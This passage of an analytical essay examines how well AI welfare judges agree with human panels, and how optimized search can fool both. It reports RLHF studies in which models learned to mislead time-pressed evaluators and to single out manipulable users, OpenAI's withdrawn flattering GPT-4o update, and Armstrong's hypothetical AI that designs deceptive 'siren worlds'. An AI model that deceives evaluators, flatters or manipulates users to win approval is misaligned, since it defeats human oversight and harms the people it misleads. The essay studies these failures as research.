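In other tests, the human labels are too noisy to be of much use. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether a language model had given in when someone attacked its position. Two people both labelled 30 of the same answers. Their agreement with each other was 0.395, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The judge did as well as a person, but with labels this noisy, the test could hardly have identified an excellent judge.

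Averages and majorities can also hide people who would be badly off. A city with an average rating of 80 might get 80 from everyone, or 88 from nine people in ten and 8 from the tenth. If raters are judging how they would fare there, the city in the second case is a terrible place for a tenth of them. The developer should publish the whole spread of ratings and ask raters separately about the residents who are worst off.

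Language models predict such splits poorly. Russo and colleagues asked models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, 32 on average, and compared how often models and people called the behavior acceptable. The shares were close when people nearly all agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' shares differed from people's by 34 percentage points, about 10 of which chance would explain. The models often gave the same answer almost every time, usually "acceptable". *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for the Moral Machine, a study that asked people from 230 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models side with the majority, but they do so with near certainty even where people are divided.

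*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found that models also overlook mixed feelings within one person. It pairs 345 high-stakes dilemmas with descriptions of characters' values and asks models whether each character would accept a given action. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when the character leaned one way despite some doubts, but when the character valued both sides equally, it recognized this only 24% of the time, worse than guessing among the three possible answers. Claude Sonnet 4 recognized it 51% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a developer who wants to know whether a judge notices divided opinion should ask it to predict the panel's split as well as give a verdict.

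### Who sits on the panel

A random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. If a future might be especially bad for such a group, the developer has to recruit its members deliberately and count their ratings separately.

The effect of nationality is less clear. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, used a questionnaire on which people rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with statements that demand sacrifices to help strangers and statements that accept harm to some people for the greater good. An English-speaking sample of 282 people, most of them college-educated, averaged 3.65 on the first kind and 3.31 on the second. Marraffini and colleagues cite another study in which 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries averaged 3.88 and 3.38. Individuals within the English-speaking sample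 differed from one another far more than the two samples' averages did.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues, however, found that life satisfaction differed widely between countries even after they adjusted for income, health, employment and other circumstances, from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The four language models put nearly all countries within half a point. People in Mexico are much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and people in Ethiopia much less. A panel of Americans might not know this any better than the models did, so one country's raters may be good enough for some questions and misleading for others. Language can matter too. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' moral judgments match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. If the panel reads the descriptions in several languages, the judge should as well.

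The models that Marraffini and colleagues tested only partly matched lay views. GPT-4 scored 3.64 on helping strangers, almost exactly the human average, but 2.04 on harming some for the greater good, where people averaged 3.31. Most of the 15 models also rated such harm lower than people did, and many of the smaller ones gave higher ratings to making sacrifices for strangers. A judge that gave the same ratings as GPT-4 would reject some futures that most people would accept. All of these models are old, and the questionnaire has only nine statements, although nine of the models gave similar answers to 90 new statements.

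### The same verdict for different reasons

An AI and a human panel may agree on a verdict for different reasons. In one case from Machidon and colleagues, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says they don't have to because they stole the car. All three people and every model rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. In cases of this type, people who gave a moral principle most often mentioned keeping promises. The models mentioned promises much less and wrote more about harm, respect and justice.

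A difference in reasons could matter under search, because a search can find cases where things that normally occur together do not. An AI that rates broken promises as bad only when they hurt someone would agree with people about most broken promises, since most do hurt someone. But it might approve a city whose government breaks every promise it makes and keeps the residents from finding out. If the panel gives reasons as well as ratings, such a difference is more likely to be noticed before a search exposes it.

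But the evidence for a large difference is weak. Two people shared only 42% of the principles they named for everyday wrongs, compared with 35% for a person and a model. The models' stated reasons may also not be what produces their verdicts, and the study had only five raters, all with a broadly Central European background. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) similarly found that five models broadly reproduced people's ratings of whistleblowing but portrayed the whistleblower's motives as kinder and less hostile than people did.

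### An AI judge under attack

Few studies have compared an AI judge with people on material that someone optimized. The closest, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), concerns harmfulness rather than welfare. Safety researchers often use AI judges to decide whether a language model has complied with a harmful request, and these judges had agreed well with people on fixed sets of answers. The paper audited four such judges on answers to 100 harmful requests. The researchers obtained the answers from four open models in five ways, including simply asking, and collected more than 6,000 human labels.

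On a subset in which half the answers were harmful, many judges did little better than guessing. The audit gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Attackers look for answers that a judge will call harmful, much as a search looks for futures that a judge will call good, and in both cases a mistake by the judge counts as a success. When the researchers corrected for such mistakes, the method that had ranked first in one comparison ranked last. Longer optimization did not make the answers more harmful by human standards.

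Other numbers in the audit conflict too. The abstract mentions 6,642 labels and the introduction 6,442. The first is probably right, since the researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid others to label 4,272. The audit also reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are more likely to be correct, because the audit also notes that the lowest harm ratings were the most common. People labelled only answers that another AI judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so about four in five of its flags were false if the counts are right, and about one in five if the percentages are.

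That selection is also the study's main limitation. It leaves out the many plain refusals that almost any judge would get right and any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so the results don't show how accurate the judges are overall. The attacks also can't explain all of the errors, since one judge was right only 45% of the time about answers that one of the models gave without an attack. The human raters labeled whether the model had complied, even if the instructions it gave would never work, and some of the disagreement may be about whether such answers count as harmful.

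For a welfare judge, however, the selection is quite realistic. A search also discards low-scoring material and leaves people with the rest, so the judge's accuracy on high-scoring material is what matters. The audit is good evidence that this accuracy can be far lower than a static test suggests, but poor evidence of how low it would be for a current model judging welfare, which is a different task from classifying harmful answers.

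Using several AI judges did not solve the problem. For some requests, all four nearly always agreed but were mostly wrong, and when three misjudged an answer, the fourth usually did too.

### When the panel and the judge are wrong together

People and AI judges can make the same errors, but a human panel is good at finding the many they don't share. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional context could reverse up to 20% of a model's moral verdicts. Smaller models were more susceptible, and people showed no such systematic shift. Comparing an AI judge's ratings with a panel's would expose this weakness.

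When the AI judge and the panel disagree, the judge is sometimes right. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a benchmark that scores models' answers to moral dilemmas against lists of considerations written by philosophers. Three leading models had scored 68% to 72% on a sample of 100 dilemmas. When Zhu and Lazar had the models write such lists themselves, the lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a comparison of 11 models, points that only the models listed outnumbered points that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. The comparison may be lenient, since AI systems did much of the matching and even a very small model covered 81%. Still, a judge that rejects a city the panel likes may be responding to something the panel missed.

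Agreement is harder to interpret. If the panel is wrong about a share *e* of the scenarios and the judge disagrees with the panel on a share *d*, the judge's error rate is between |*e* − *d*| and *e* + *d*. The same 1% disagreement means the judge is wrong 1% of the time if the panel is always right, but 9% to 11% of the time if the panel is wrong 10% of the time.

Shared errors matter more in a search. Suppose a panel reviews the top-rated futures in the million-future example, approves the 10 excellent ones and rejects 90 of the roughly 100 bad ones. Even with a panel this accurate, about half of the approved futures are bad.

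A fresh panel can share an AI's blind spots, because the AI learned from people much like the new raters. Delphi, an early model of moral judgment, learned from 1.75 million human judgments, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* most of them came from educated crowd workers in the United States. Ratings from a new panel of such workers would not be in Delphi's training data, but they would probably reflect many of the same blind spots.

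The contented city may fall into one of them. Bronsteen and colleagues asked 1,128 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well life was going for someone who was happy but lacked something else, or who had that thing but was unhappy. In one version, Jenny happily teaches ballet in a small town but always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she has the life she wanted and is miserable. Happy people who had not got what they wanted scored 5.57 on average, and unhappy people who had got it scored 3.71. Happy people without success also scored higher than unhappy people with it, by 5.02 to 3.89. In earlier experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron, people rated the life of a cheerful man who does not know that his family and friends despise him, and his good mood affected their ratings much more than the deception did.

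So a panel might well like the contented city. These experiments don't settle whether it would, because Jenny can still wish for Paris, and the participants gave some weight to satisfied wishes and to achievement. It is also debatable whether that would be a mistake. If happiness is all that matters for welfare, the judge's 96 points may be correct.

A developer can test whether raters missed the loss of wishes or accepted it by giving half the panel the original description and the other half a version that states outright that nobody in the city can form new wishes. If 70% approve of the first version and 20% of the second, most of the approval came from people who overlooked the remark. If 70% approve of both, they know about the loss and don't mind it. They might still change their minds after hearing objections, which is a reason to let panels deliberate. The test works only for flaws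 the developer knows about, and a stranger future may have one that neither the developer nor the raters would recognize.

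## Futures that people cannot judge reliably

A human panel can catch an AI judge's errors only where the panel's own verdict is reliable. For some futures it probably isn't, because the description hides the bad feature, the future is too complex for people to grasp as a whole, or people's values give no settled answer. A variant of the contented city illustrates each case.

In the *concealed city*, a drug in the drinking water stops people from forming new wishes, but the description omits it. Panelists like the city because they don't know about the drug. Adding a sentence about the drug would fix the problem, but someone has to know to ask for it.

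The description of the *sprawling city* is complete, but it fills a library because the city has a million districts, each with its own laws, customs and medicine. In 100 districts, forty harmless-looking rules combine to prevent anyone who grows up there from forming new wishes. A panel that reads about 1,000 randomly chosen district descriptions has only a 10% chance of seeing even one of the 100, and its members would still have to work out what the forty rules do together. They already have more information than they can use, so they need a short, accurate account of the part that matters, from a source they have reason to trust.

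In the *consenting city*, the panel knows and can understand every relevant fact. All the residents chose as adults, after years of thought, to give up forming new wishes. None has asked to reverse the choice, but they would have to form a new wish to ask. Some panelists call the city good, others call it bad, and many change their answer when the question changes slightly. More facts about the city would not resolve this, because the panelists have no settled view on whether such a life is good, though longer reflection might give them one.

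Testers can partly tell why a panel's judgments of a described future are unreliable. If stating a feature outright changes most verdicts, the original description hid it. If verdicts change when the same facts come in a different order, the panelists' values are probably unsettled. For very long descriptions, the developer can plant some flaws that are easy to find and some that are hard, then count how many the panel finds. A single sentence might reveal one flaw, while another follows only from two passages a hundred pages apart. The developer can plant only the flaws it can think of.

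### Worlds that pass inspection

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) argued that people who inspect possible futures and choose the most attractive one are likely to choose badly. He imagined a secretly malevolent AI, far more intelligent than people, that designs worlds for them to inspect. Any world they approve comes about exactly as designed. The AI has to carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to present.

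1. People inspect a world using what Armstrong calls *inspection criteria*. These include their values and also all their ways of looking: first impressions, follow-up questions, summary statistics and clever schemes for finding out what is really going on.
2. A whole future universe is far more complicated than these criteria.
3. A capable designer can therefore satisfy all the criteria and still fit enormous suffering into whatever they do not reach. Armstrong calls the result a *siren world*.
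4. A siren world is possible whether or not anyone designs it, so an unlimited search through possible worlds will come across one even without a malevolent AI.

Armstrong moves a little too quickly from simple criteria to hidden suffering, because a simple criterion can also be strict. Requiring that a world truly contain no feeling creatures would rule out all suffering, but it would also rule out every good future, so nobody would use it. Armstrong therefore needs the stronger premise that any criteria loose enough to admit good worlds will also admit some terrible ones. That is plausible for something as large as a universe, but he does not prove it, and he makes an exception for perfect criteria, which would already settle what is valuable.

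Siren worlds may also be rare. Each must contain both suffering and the means to conceal it, and being happy is probably easier than faking happiness while miserable. If good worlds greatly outnumber siren worlds, someone who picks at random among the best-looking worlds will probably get a good one.

Armstrong answers that a search for approval instead favours what he calls a *marketing world*, which ranks high because everything in it serves to win over the inspector. It may be awful in every other respect, though nobody has deliberately hidden anything terrible there. He imagines two superintelligences competing for the best score on a scale they both know. One looks after independently happy people and leaves them alone. The other controls lifelike puppets that can display any feeling on demand. The puppets will score higher, because real people do not spend their days proving to a possible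 observer that they are happy. By this reasoning, the contented city's near-perfect reports, year after year, should already worry a careful reader.

The argument still applies when developers add more checks. If a world has to pass a summary score, then an automated test and then a quick look by a person, the search will favour worlds that pass all three. The same can happen with a fresh human panel. Suppose the developer keeps searching and showing the panel the next winner until it approves one. If the panel wrongly approves 1 bad future in 50, and the search keeps returning bad ones, there is a 64% chance that the panel will approve one within 50 rounds, even if it is made up of new people each time.

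Inspecting a possible future can also change the person inspecting it. Armstrong describes a siren world that at first looks complicated and wrong, with a hint of something more. As the inspector looks closer, they seem to learn what goodness really means and all their doubts are resolved, while the suffering stays hidden. A commenter described a cruder version, in which inspectors ask for a picture of a random place on Earth in the predicted future. The picture shows a billboard with a persuasive argument for building a machine that makes paperclips, along with instructions. The inspectors follow the instructions, which makes the decision they had meant to make irrelevant.

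### Training for approval

Developers routinely train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this training affects people's ability to check the answers. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a long passage was correct, then compared their decisions with the known solutions.

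Training made the models better at convincing the human evaluators but not at doing the tasks. The evaluators' false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 on the programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead the evaluators.

The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators worked under time pressure, so the results are weak evidence of how a patient panel would do with a current model. The errors were also measurable because the tasks had known correct answers, which nobody has for strange futures. The experiment is closest to the sprawling city, because the evaluators had all the information they needed but not enough time to work through it.

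Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) later found similar effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating the others normally. A random panel may miss a group that small, and one or two people from it would barely affect the panel's average.

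In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users in its trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements looked good. People noticed this mild case of selecting for approval within days, but they would not notice a flaw in a distant future so quickly.

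### Searching less

Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. One version is to call a world acceptable if people would judge it really great, and then choose randomly among the acceptable worlds instead of taking the highest-rated one. Another is to look through a small number of worlds, or to stop at the first acceptable one, as a commenter suggested.

The number of worlds searched should be well above 1/*a* and well below 1/*s*, where *a* is the share of worlds that are acceptable and good, and *s* is the much smaller share that are siren or marketing worlds. Suppose that *a* is one in a million and *s* is one in a trillion. A search of 10 million random worlds will almost certainly include a good one, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a siren or marketing world. A search of 100 trillion will include about 100 siren or marketing worlds, and will return one of them if it picks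 the world that scores highest. Choosing at random among the worlds that look acceptable would go wrong only about once in a million times, however many worlds are searched. Nobody knows the values of *a* and *s*, and Armstrong guessed that finding good worlds at random might take at least a trillion tries.

Armstrong therefore also proposed limiting the search to realistic worlds. Suppose that people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that could shape the future, such as whether to buy a certain stock or support a certain charity. These decisions can combine in 2²⁵ ways, which gives about 33.5 million possible futures, probably too few to include a marketing world. Because the decisions are important, at least one combination is fairly likely to turn out well. He added the crucial condition that none of the decisions may switch on an AI that is trying to win the inspectors' approval.

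That condition is harder to meet than it looks. One commenter imagined that a decision to buy shares in a small AI company leads, years later, to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine will exist only if the inspectors choose its world, so it has a reason to make that world look good to them. Another commenter pointed out that building an AI with the right values is harder than building one with slightly wrong values, and that worlds run by an AI of the second kind may look very attractive. Such worlds could then be common, and a random choice among worlds that look acceptable would often pick one.

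Armstrong's remedy works only if most worlds that look acceptable are acceptable. He expects this because siren and marketing worlds have to meet very specific criteria, but a world can also look good because of an ordinary mistake. In the million-future example, the condition fails because most of the top-rated futures are bad.

Another objection in the comments on *Siren worlds* is that aiming for a lower rating may not help even if the inspectors are fallible, because their ratings are still the best available estimate of how good a world is. The top-rated world may well be worse than the best possible world, but that is no reason to expect it to be worse than a random world with a lower rating. Armstrong replied that raising a rating takes effort away from other things. For example, if people want apples and the rating is based on bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has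 no apples.

Which side is right depends on how common very large errors in the ratings are, as in the model from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

A third critic doubted that marketing worlds would appear, because the things people value tend to occur together. An engineer who optimizes a car for speed and efficiency will get an aerodynamic car without aiming for one. Similarly, the critic argued, a society with good education, sexual equality and a fair distribution of wealth will probably also have little crime. Armstrong answered that a request for the lowest possible abortion rate might lead to a world with no conception, or with no people.

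The car is a good example because physics ties air resistance to speed, and no design can change that. The link between reporting satisfaction and having a good life is weaker. It holds among people as they are now, but a search that may change the people can break it, as in the contented city.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose earlier proposal had inspired the siren worlds, did not see why anyone would let the search be more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. His own proposal used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, not to look for good worlds. Limiting the search this way is sensible for a designer, but testers cannot assume that everyone who uses a judge will do so. Years later, a reader asked whether the lesson was to model one's uncertainty carefully instead of avoiding optimization. Armstrong largely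 agreed, but thought that some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

### Flaws that nobody can explain

A completely honest and very capable adviser would solve the problem of the concealed city, because people could ask what was wrong with it. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) asks whether even such an adviser could fail, because a world might be terrible in a way that no human could follow. He thinks such worlds must exist, because people can take in only a limited number of descriptions, and even fewer if the explanation must not change their values. Nothing guarantees that every world beyond this limit is good.

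Armstrong argues that the adviser could still give a useful summary. Human values come from people, so there must be some procedure for working out what they are, or it would make no sense to call the world terrible. The adviser could name the value that the world violates and explain which part of the procedure led to it. If even that were impossible, he finds it hard to see how the world could violate human values at all.

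One commenter compared the problem to Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Similarly, a world might be bad even though no explanation could show it. Armstrong replied that this was exactly what he feared. Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that a good summary might show why a world is bad in the way a proof picks out the few facts about a system that establish a result. For the sprawling city, the summary would name one of the 100 districts and the forty rules that matter there. This leaves open whether real AI systems can supply summaries that people have reason to trust, which is a question about AI-assisted judgment.

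Kaj Sotala, another commenter, distinguished between worlds whose inhabitants suffer and worlds that only outsiders find repellent. His example of the second kind is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people are shallowly happy and have little individuality. He thought such a world has low value but is not a hell, and that detecting great suffering is easier than first working out everything people value. Armstrong replied that finding suffering may be impossible if a superintelligence has disguised it.

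The contented city is like *Brave New World*. If Sotala is right, accepting it would be a much smaller mistake than accepting a city full of secret torture. A single false acceptance rate would hide that difference, so testers could report the two kinds of error separately. They would also have to consider how a city came to be contented, since Sotala noted that forcing people into such a world could itself cause great suffering.

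Armstrong worried that explanations change people's values, and asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture without some change in theirs. Sotala thought the change would mostly affect what people want as a means to something else. Armstrong disagreed. He argued that on many questions people have no basic values until someone asks them, and that the values they then form depend on how the question is worded.

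His example was a 1948 survey experiment in which Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send news home. A little over a third said yes when this question came first, but nearly three quarters said yes when they had just been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The earlier question reminded people of fairness without giving them any information about Communist reporters, and many apparently had no fixed view on how much fairness should count. A panel judging the consenting city could be just as easy to sway.

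### Values outside familiar situations

More generally, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, saw no reason in 2018 to expect human values to avoid the failures seen in machine learning. Machine learning systems often fail on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered or selected to cause errors, and on situations unlike those they learned from. Dai had once thought of human errors as something like software bugs that show up in rare cases. He now suspected that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it.

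In Dai's view, even a well-meaning AI could push people out of that region. It might give them power faster than their moral development could keep up with, invent entertainments they cannot resist, or offer philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Just by trying to find out what people like most, it could end up searching for adversarial examples to their values. An AI with bad intentions would have an advantage over defenders, because it can easily measure whether it has changed someone's mind, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

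Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside familiar environments. But people can also reason explicitly and recognize when they don't understand a situation, which should help them notice that something is wrong. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas the adversarial examples that fool machines are often very close to the machines' training data.

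Dai granted that reasoning may reach the right answers, given time and friendly people to talk to. Before then it can often be wrong, and perhaps only a few people reason well enough to reach those answers. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both can err in the same direction, as when people argue themselves into what they already want to believe. He mentioned Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which people had exploited such weaknesses in others without help from a superintelligence.

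Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly by standards they would endorse on reflection, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. He asked what the analogy to machine learning security adds to this, since the detailed problem and the possible solutions seemed to him quite different. He disagreed with Dai mostly about how important and tractable the problem is compared with others.

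Research on vision offers some evidence about how time affects judgment. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that images altered to fool neural networks also misled people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. This fits Shah's view of quick judgments but is not evidence about slow ones. A search could also make slow judgments fail if it selected futures for the quality of the arguments in their favour.

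Another reader asked Dai how a value could be mistaken. An image classifier is wrong when it calls a cat a dog, the reader argued, but there may be no higher standard for values to violate. The reader also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than to rank them at random. Dai answered that some values seem more arbitrary than others, such as those caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain. He then revised his view, suggesting that people value things through simplified mental models of the world and cannot build such a model when a situation is alien enough.

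This revision matters for the panel because its members can fail in two ways. A panelist with sound values may be unable to picture life in the sprawling city, and a better explanation may fix that. In the consenting city, the panelist has a clear picture but still no stable answer. Dai's evidence for this second kind of error is mostly by analogy, and it does not establish how narrow a range of futures people can judge sensibly.

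### The life one already has

People may also reject a strange future just because it is not the life they know. The standard example is the *experience machine*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. Its users float in a tank while the machine gives them any experiences they like, all of which feel entirely real. Most people say they would not plug in, and philosophers often conclude that people care about more than how their lives feel.

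Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now stay or return to reality.

| What the students learned about their real life | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
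| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality were what mattered most, large majorities should have left in the last two cases. De Brigard concluded that much of the usual refusal comes from *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever one already has. But bias need not explain all of it, since people have good reason to hesitate when leaving the machine means losing everyone they think they know.

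In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove such distractions. When he tested Nozick's version, 84% of participants refused to plug in. He then asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Participants had to assume that the machine works perfectly, ignore the effects on the stranger's family and friends, and say what would be best for him. In this version, 55% chose the machine.

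The change is large, but Weijers altered several things at once, so the two figures do not show how much of it comes from status quo bias. Responses to the better question were almost evenly split, which does not refute Nozick, but the change shows that a strong majority against a strange life can depend on details that have little to do with how good that life is.

A developer can borrow both designs. Some panelists would decide whether to move to the contented city. Others would imagine that they have always lived there, have just learned that they cannot form new wishes, and can now have this ability restored. A third group would judge what is best for a stranger. If most of the first group refuse to move in and most of the second refuse to have the ability restored, their verdicts depend on the starting point, and the panel's rejection of the city is poor evidence that the judge was wrong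 to approve it. If nearly everyone in the second group wants the ability restored, the rejection is much stronger evidence.

### Good futures that repel people

The experience machine suggests that panels can be too hard on unfamiliar lives, and Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that we should expect this of any truly good future. He asks how Benjamin Franklin would react to the early 21st century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky is sure that he would also be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". Yudkowsky expects a good future to affect people today in much the same way because it would be better, not because it would have a dark secret or have been reached by evil means.

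If a human panel wrongly rejects a good future, an AI judge that correctly approves it will appear to have made a false acceptance. Developers who trained the judge to agree with the panel would then make its judgments less accurate.

But most shocking futures are bad. Yudkowsky himself says that very few discomforts come from things getting better, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying fallacies. The Franklin example is also imaginary, and it relies on the judgment of people who grew up in the world he would be assessing.

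In *Why describing utopia goes badly*, Holden Karnofsky says he used opinion polling to look for a utopia with broad appeal, though he concedes the exercise may have been goofy. In *Visualizing utopia*, he expects that a utopia resembling today's world with a few definite improvements will seem clearly better but not inspiring, while a radical one will sound more perfect but also more frightening. If he is right, a panel will tend to favour modest improvements, whichever kind of future is better.

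Yudkowsky tried the exercise on himself. He invented a fictional world out of ideas that offended him but were arguably good, such as getting rid of textbooks and treating people who discuss science in public the way we now treat people who give away the end of a film. To his surprise, he liked this world better than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look "sober and safe and sane". He found it so seductive that he had to work to resist it, and he began to doubt some of his old convictions.

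Armstrong's inspector goes through a similar process before approving a siren world. Yudkowsky's growing enthusiasm could mean that he discovered something about what is good, or that he talked himself into a bad idea. He noticed this danger and suspected that it is greatest when a world fits a single person too well.

A panel that has to answer "good" or "bad" will give verdicts on such worlds anyway. It is better to let panelists answer that they cannot tell, and to report how much the result depends on those cases. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 optimized scenarios, calls 600 bad and 200 good, and cannot judge the other 200. The AI judge accepts 6 of the 600 bad scenarios, which looks like a false acceptance rate of 1%. It also accepts 150 of the 200 unjudged scenarios. The true rate is slightly below 1% if those 150 are good and the other 50 are bad, but about 21% if the reverse is true.

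## Endorsement after deliberation as the standard

People often change their minds about a strange future once they have thought about it. Suppose 60 of 100 panelists approve of the contented city after one reading. They then learn what the remark about public health implies, listen to people who disagree, and vote again six weeks later. This time only 25 approve. Most of us would trust the second vote more, and would count it as evidence against a judge that gave the city 96 points.

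This suggests a reference standard in which the right verdict on a future is the one people would hold after learning the facts and thinking well. Approval that lasts through this process is called *reflective endorsement*. In the consenting city, everyone already knows the facts, so the standard works only if more thought would settle the question.

This view has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, people's considered verdict is what makes a future good, so it cannot be wrong. In the weaker form, the verdict is only the best evidence we can get. A forum post co-written by crazy88 uses this distinction to defend Yudkowsky's version of the idea. A definition of what is good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a method of finding out what is good only has to be accurate enough. Testing an AI judge requires only the weaker form.

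### What counts as thinking well

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known answer in 1971 and called it *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts from *considered judgments*, which are moral judgments they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until the principles and judgments are consistent.

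A panelist might feel sure that the contented city is bad and also believe that a life is good to the extent that the person living it is satisfied. These views conflict, so the panelist can either give up the principle or keep it and decide that the judgment about the city was mistaken.

In the *narrow* version of the method, people make only small corrections to their initial judgments. In the *wide* version, which Rawls preferred, they consider every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and the relevant science, and they may revise anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the pure form of this "an impossibly demanding method", so any real panel will only approximate it.

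Rawls also wanted to exclude judgments that people make with hesitation. Critics reply that this can discard judgments that reflection should have built on. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments whose faint attraction to equality would be excluded because it is hesitant. A developer likewise has to decide whether to exclude panelists who say they cannot tell whether the consenting city is good, though they may be the ones whose views would develop most.

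Other philosophers describe an ideal person instead of a method. The standard example is Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*, from 1952. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake, and is free of passion, consistent, and otherwise normal. If the observer also knew which futures are good, using the observer to explain what is good would be circular.

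*Full-information accounts of well-being* replace Firth's single observer with a fully informed version of each person. On these accounts, what is good for someone is what they would want if they fully understood their options. The simplest version goes wrong when someone would benefit from learning something. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look. Peter Railton therefore proposed asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want.

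Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that this adviser needs some goodwill. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning it good for the neighbour. But requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the account is supposed to explain.

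Under full-information accounts, we would consult the residents of the contented city as well as outsiders. But the residents cannot form new wishes, so telling them about other ways of living might not change what they want. To get useful advice from them, we would first have to imagine them with that ability restored, and anyone who insists on that step has already taken a view about what the city did to them.

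Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to humanity as a whole, as a goal for an extremely powerful AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would guide the AI only as far as people's extrapolated wishes agree.

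Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how much to trust such an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the resulting wish is. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

When these are large, he wanted the AI to be more cautious about acting on a "yes" than about heeding a "no". If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. A developer could borrow this rule by calling a strange future good only if, say, three quarters of the panel approve of it after deliberation. The judge would then have to reject some futures that a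 smaller majority likes.

### Nobody can live every life

To choose between two lives with full information, a person may need to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the approach unworkable. The argument, as the post by crazy88 reconstructs it, goes roughly like this:

1. A person can evaluate some lives only by living them.
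2. Living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias.
3. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next one, and recover all the memories at the end.
4. Remembering a life among thousands of others is quite unlike living it, so the adviser may still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser mad.

Sobel added that a person's informed self would change over time, so there would be many advisers who disagree with one another. An adviser who had known far better lives might also see an ordinary life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person living it would be better off dead.

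Connie Rosati (1995) made a related argument. To appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful insensitivity, the adviser would have to be so changeable that it had no personality left from which to prefer either. She also doubted that people would have reason to care what such an adviser wanted. Sarch (2010) disputes an assumption of this second argument, that something can be good for a person only if that person can care about it.

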